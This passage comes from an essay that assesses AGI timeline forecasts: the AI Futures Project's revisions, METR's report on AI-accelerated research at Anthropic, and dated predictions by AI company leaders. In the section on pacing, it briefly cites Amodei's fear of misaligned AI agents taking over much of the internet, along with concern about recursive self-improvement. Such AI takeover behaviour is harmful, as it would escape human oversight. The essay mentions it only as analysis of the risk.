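| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 |
| 70% | October 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 60% | March 2028 | June 2028 |

Using the month given in the story moves the 75 percent date from summer to autumn. The difference is small, but as large as some of the revisions the team announces. The Automated Coder is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder, which may justify part of the difference.

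The August calculation assumes that the current pace continues, so it leaves out a larger correction that the team made in February. They expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and this moved their stretched date from late 2027 to mid-2028.

### November's surprise

On November 10, 2026, the team published another revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028. In remarks quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland wrote that his median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030.

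The main cause was METR's report on Anthropic, where four researchers had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the report's central finding that an index combining many test scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, then rose by about 29 points a year from October 2025. The later rate is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

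METR guessed that AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9. If so, AI contributes 0.72, which alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The scenario does not reach that level until five months later, and even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given it less than a 4 percent chance.

The team tried several ways of estimating when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
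|---|---|
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's speedup | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date, and I think it is the weakest. It discards more than 96 percent of the simulations and relies on the few that produced the right speedup for November, which may have done so for the wrong reasons. When the team also required the simulations to match a much smaller speedup in May, the date moved later. The team tried to find what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

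The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from the public version, saying the data could help competitors. The removed data include the evidence for METR's view that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

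In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings on whether AI is automating AI research, came to think people were reacting to them too strongly. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI might automate AI research. They doubt that an AI superb at AI research would go on to beat the top experts in every field, because that may require data from fields where data is slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the speedup comes from more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training.

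This seems to me the best objection to the 35 to 65 percent forecast, but it does little to weaken the forecast for the superhuman researcher. Mowshowitz, who thinks the revisions go in the right direction, still gives that milestone somewhat less than even odds for 2027.

### What would count as being wrong

Since August 2026, the team's dates have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. The AI Futures Project admits that its earlier documents implied the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Any change in the dates between April and August could therefore partly reflect a change in what was being forecast.

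The condition that nobody slows down makes the dates earlier than they would be in an unconditional forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman researcher a 55 percent chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. Her overall chance is 44 percent, so she thinks it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down, but probably won't once she accounts for the chance of a slowdown.

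Excluding deliberate slowdowns also makes the forecasts harder to test. If the superhuman researcher has not appeared by the end of 2027 and nobody has held AI back, the team will have been wrong about something they thought likely. If governments have stopped large training runs, the forecast will be untested. The result will be harder to judge if one company has delayed a model for a few months or a new law has slowed some projects, because November's wording excludes any "substantial" deliberate slowdown but leaves unclear how long a delay must be to count. The team is also campaigning for a pause, and any success would make it harder to learn whether its dates were right.

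## Dates given by the heads of AI companies

Outside forecasters learned how fast Anthropic was moving only when METR published its report. The heads of AI companies see new models months before the public does, and they decide how much to spend on the next ones. They also need investors to believe the spending will pay off. Several of them have given dates for AGI or something like it, and some of those dates have passed.

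### Dates that passed, moved or held

| Who and when | Milestone | Date and stated confidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Held; not yet due |
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Less than five years | Missed |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | "Probably" 2025 | Missed |
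| Musk, January 2026 | The same | Perhaps by the end of 2026, no later than 2027 | Moved; first date weeks away |
| Sam Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | "Possible" in "a few thousand days" | Not yet due |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029, when President Trump's term ends | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | A goal for September 2026 | Date passed; outcome debatable |
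| OpenAI, October 2025 | A true automated AI researcher | A goal for March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Demis Hassabis, 2025 | AGI | Five to ten years | Held; not yet due |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Not met so far; a few months left |

Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, has changed his forecast the least. He gave the dates in the table to the blogger who interviewed AI researchers in 2011, and he said on a podcast in October 2023 that he still put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent. He says he formed this view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so his 2028 is not independent support for Kurzweil's 2029. In December 2025 Legg applied his date to "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. He expected AI to match exceptional people some years later.

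Musk has repeatedly postponed his date for an AI smarter than every person, as he did his deadlines for brain implants. In the five and a half years between his first and last statements in the table, the date moved by only a year and a half, from mid-2025 to the end of 2026. The wait he predicted therefore shrank from five years to 21 months and then to 11, though he has been consistently too early. By late 2026 AI had outdone every mathematician on some problems but still wrote mediocre fiction, and none of his three statements explains how anyone could tell that an AI is smarter than every person.

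Altman's statements are harder to score. Two thousand days from September 2024 ends in March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032, and he commits to very little by saying "possible". OpenAI's dates are more exact, but they are goals. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company plans its work around them and that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". A manager may set a goal she expects to miss, so we cannot infer from the March 2028 goal when OpenAI thinks an automated researcher will probably exist. Whether OpenAI met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 depends on how much one expects of an intern. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward the 2028 goal.

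Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, mostly gives ranges. In 2024 he recalled that the founders had planned DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project, and he thought it was on track. In January 2026 he stood by a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade. His date is about two years later than Legg's, but he defines AGI more strictly, as a system with every cognitive ability that people have, including the inventiveness that produced general relativity.

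### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic's forecast is the easiest to test because the company described what it expected in more detail than its rivals did. In March 2025 it sent the White House recommendations on AI policy and announced that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defined that term in an October 2024 essay, and he also calls such AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Ryan Greenblatt examined the forecast in autumn 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and knew of no other AI company with an official date.

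| Part of the definition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Arguable in mathematics; not shown in most fields |
| Can prove unsolved theorems | Met |
| Can write extremely good novels | Not met |
| Can write difficult codebases from scratch | Largely met where the results are easy to check |
| Can use whatever a remote worker uses, including video, a mouse and the internet | Met |
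| Does all remote work better than the most capable people | Not met |
| Completes tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own | Met for hours and often days; weeks only for some software |
| Can run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person | Hard to check from outside |

Mathematics is the clearest success. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz credits Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge with proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight. In software, a Claude user named Eli Tyre spent 70 hours of his own attention over two months building programs that would once have taken at least 7,000 hours. The 7,000-hour figure is Claude's own estimate, so it deserves some suspicion.

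Models fail most clearly at fiction. The journalist Kelsey Piper gives them the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asks what comes next. She finds that they write better when asked to predict the scene than when asked to write one, but that good prose is still very hard to get. Dan Hendrycks, however, thinks Google's newest model writes very well.

A definition with this many parts could leave people arguing for years over whether AI has met it. Greenblatt therefore worked out what such an AI would have to be able to do:

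- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people do it now
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States

He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027". Automated AI research matters most because a company's own staff would soon know whether they had it. Automation in other fields could take longer to confirm, since an AI might need months to learn how a particular laboratory works.

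### Which probability Anthropic meant

Anthropic's confidence depends on which of its documents one reads.

| Document | What it claims about powerful AI |
|---|---|
| Amodei's 2024 essay | Could come as early as 2026, but could also take much longer |
| The submission to the White House | Could come as soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| The same submission | Will be built during this administration |
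| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |

The boldest claim about the date appears in the blog post, with a citation to the essay, which is far more cautious. Greenblatt noticed this mismatch. "Could" might mean a 25 percent chance, while a promise that someone will build the AI by January 2029 suggests about 80 percent. He settled on about 50 percent for early 2027, so a single miss would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

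Amodei was more explicit in February 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in the episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He was about 90 percent sure that a "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years, and had a fifty-fifty hunch that it would take one to three years. His earlier date of early 2027 is at the near end of that shorter range, so he had softened the forecast but not withdrawn it.

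### How the prediction stands

Greenblatt himself put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6 percent. To find out early who was right, he compressed the schedule from *AI 2027* to end in March 2027 and compared the intermediate steps with what he expected.

| Date | What the Anthropic forecast would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes day-long tasks |
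| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected AI in December 2026 to look like the row for March 2026, but it moved much faster. The trend he relied on gave a time horizon of about 3 hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours in the spring. He expected AI companies to be earning about $100 billion a year by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed that figure in July 2026.

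The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose figures imply that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Greenblatt had estimated that this would require engineers to be about ten times as fast. His estimate is rough and covers only engineering, whereas AI may also be helping researchers choose experiments. But a tenfold engineering speedup would put Anthropic somewhere between the September and December rows, about where its forecast requires it to be. The Indian Express reports that staff who use Anthropic's best internal model rate themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though that figure comes from informal polls.

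The prediction in the December row has not come true. People still direct the research, and AI mostly assists them. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish broadly agreed with METR's report, including its finding that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

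Anthropic will probably miss its date, but Greenblatt's 6 percent estimate now looks much too low. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Greenblatt places powerful AI somewhat beyond that milestone. For Anthropic's forecast to come true, that AI researcher would have to arrive in the first months of 2027 and improve quickly in other fields. If the forecast is off by a year, critics will have been right that Anthropic would miss its date, but most of their own forecasts will have been further off.

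Anthropic's leaders have lately talked about a different milestone, AI that builds its own successor. In January 2026 Amodei thought this might be only one or two years away. In May Jack Clark, another co-founder, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that it was more likely than not by the end of 2028. A month later a timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the year as "20XX?". Clark had confirmed the early-2027 forecast in September 2025. His new date doesn't strictly contradict it, because anything likely by 2027 is also likely by 2028, but it is what one would expect if his median estimate had moved later.

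### Claims that AGI is already here

While some company leaders were giving dates for AGI, other people said it had already arrived. The economist Tyler Cowen declared in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI. In February 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that current models had general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They saw no reason to require a machine to master every field, since nobody requires this of a person. Huang and Brockman made their claims in September, and by December many chief executives were suggesting that AGI had arrived, according to *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

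Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, a later model than o3, at 57 percent of the way to AGI. They and Cowen disagreed little about what the models could do, but they used different standards for AGI. Cowen asked whether a model answered hard questions better than he had expected AGI to. In Hendrycks's test, brilliance in one ability could not make up for a lack of long-term memory. AI had not met the standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter by December 2026 either, since much economically valuable work is physical and AI still needed people to direct its research.

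Sarma and colleagues explain why uneven abilities make it hard to tell how close a system is to AGI. A system that beats people in 80 percent of fields may be very close or very far, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. Most employers will not care if it can't write novels, but if it can't notice its own mistakes over a month of work, it can't replace many people, however well it does elsewhere.

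Clark made a larger claim in October, when he told an audience at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that "the singularity is here," as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. He meant that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, and METR's evidence a few weeks later supported him. Kurzweil's singularity, in which humans merge with machines, is still far off. Clark also said he expects all of science to speed up, so even by his own account the change had only begun.

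### Who moved the goalposts

Supporters of these claims complain that skeptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, and they have good examples. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After Deep Blue won, he concluded that chess needed less intelligence than he had thought. Skeptics likewise discounted the Turing test once language models passed it.

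A critic who changes the standard may be right to do so, because a test is only a sign of the ability people care about. Hofstadter, for example, learned something true about chess. Models can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed an answer option that had been removed from MMLU exam questions 57 percent of the time, presumably because it had seen some of the questions in training. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to resist memorization, and his team has since released two harder sets as models improved. Skeptics can be proved wrong only if they name the next test before a model takes it.

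Companies have changed their language too. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. That August he called AGI "not a super useful term". Amodei prefers "powerful AI", and Afifi-Sabet reports that President Trump prefers "superintelligence". A company that drops the term "AGI" can avoid admitting that a date has passed, or claim success early by a looser standard.

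Dropping the word "AGI" can also make a forecast easier to check. "An automated AI researcher by March 2028" is easier to check than "AGI soon", even if OpenAI calls it a goal. The word has also had legal consequences, because parts of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on a declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Brockman's remark that "we're there" was an opinion and not a formal declaration, which would have needed the panel's verification.

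### Inside knowledge or commercial interest

Company leaders may give short dates because they have seen evidence that nobody else has, such as the three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders had underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR judges it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that even the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

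Short dates also help to raise money. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice its valuation in the previous funding round. It planned to spend $518 billion on data centers and chips, after revenue of about $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025. An investor who expected powerful AI in 2060 would not invest on those terms. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) describes AI that builds its own successors as the core of the business plan, and reports the company's warning that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this.

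Neither explanation accounts for Legg, who arrived at his date about a decade before he had a company. As with the AGI researchers in Armstrong and Sotala's data, founders' optimism may have come before their careers, so they could have short timelines without having inside information or lying. Kokotajlo kept his short timelines after he left OpenAI and no longer had a product to promote. People with inside information also disagree about the date. In 2025 Greenblatt knew of nobody else at Anthropic who expected powerful AI quite as soon as Amodei and Clark did, though many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

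Short-range predictions can help separate the explanations, because a leader with real inside knowledge should beat outsiders on them. Amodei's record is mixed. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. He later called the first part "absolutely true" of Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to many of its teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic's engineers added to shared software, and a higher share if single-use scripts are counted. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI writes "most of the code" at major AI companies, which is still less than he had suggested for March 2026. He was too early about code, even though his own staff could have given him the figures,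 but he was closer than Greenblatt about how much AI would speed up research.

Independent access would provide better evidence. METR could publish its conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them, and McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's cuts make the work harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR doesn't sell AI models.

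A company's spending might be better evidence of what it expects than its publications are. A company that expected a "country of geniuses" within two years would want to buy nearly every chip it could. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei was asked whether Anthropic was buying too few for its own timelines. Cautious buying doesn't prove that he was insincere, because a company that borrows heavily to prepare for 2027 may go bankrupt if the technology arrives in 2028.

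A statement is more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests than when it serves them. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, some people took it as proof that he was sincere. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that others saw it as a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale. Anthropic has given up little so far. It has agreed to admit outside evaluators but, as Mowshowitz notes, will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If it delayed a profitable model while its rivals went ahead, the marketing explanation would be much harder to believe.

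### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A chief executive's forecast about AI can affect how AI develops. The best-studied precedent is Moore's law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In 1965 Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later changed the period to two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how this observation became a plan. By 1994 the American chip industry was using it as the baseline for its official roadmap. Toolmakers, chip designers and investors could all prepare for the same generation of chips at the same time, and firms expected to lose to their competitors if they fell behind.

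OpenAI's March 2028 goal works in a similar way inside one company, because its managers organize research around the date. Across the industry, a forecast that AGI is near leads investors to pay for data centers, which let researchers train larger models and run more experiments. If AGI then arrives on time, the forecast will have helped cause it. This only works for what Armstrong and Sotala call grind, such as making components smaller. Funding can pay more people to look for a missing insight, but it can't guarantee that they will find it by 2028.

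A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI progress has become "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet. He proposes placing outside evaluators in every leading company, having democratic countries limit the pace of progress, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger. If governments believe his warning and act on it, AGI will come later than he expected.

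Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call. Alberto reports that Trump refused, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The expectation that powerful AI is close can therefore frighten some people into slowing down and make others want to get there first. Anthropic had already seen this problem. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the company favored a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

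In November Amodei went further, asking Congress for legal speed limits, among other measures, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. The limits would restrain automated AI research, which Anthropic has predicted and is trying to build as a central part of its business plan. Greenblatt treats this same ability as the minimum for powerful AI.

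Such a law would make later dates, including OpenAI's, harder to score. It is unlikely to excuse a miss by Anthropic. The company attached no condition about slowdowns to its March 2025 forecast, and by December 2026 the pacing campaign had led to outside evaluators and promises but no general limit on training. If AI still can't do AI research on its own in July 2027, it will most likely be because the work was harder than Anthropic expected.
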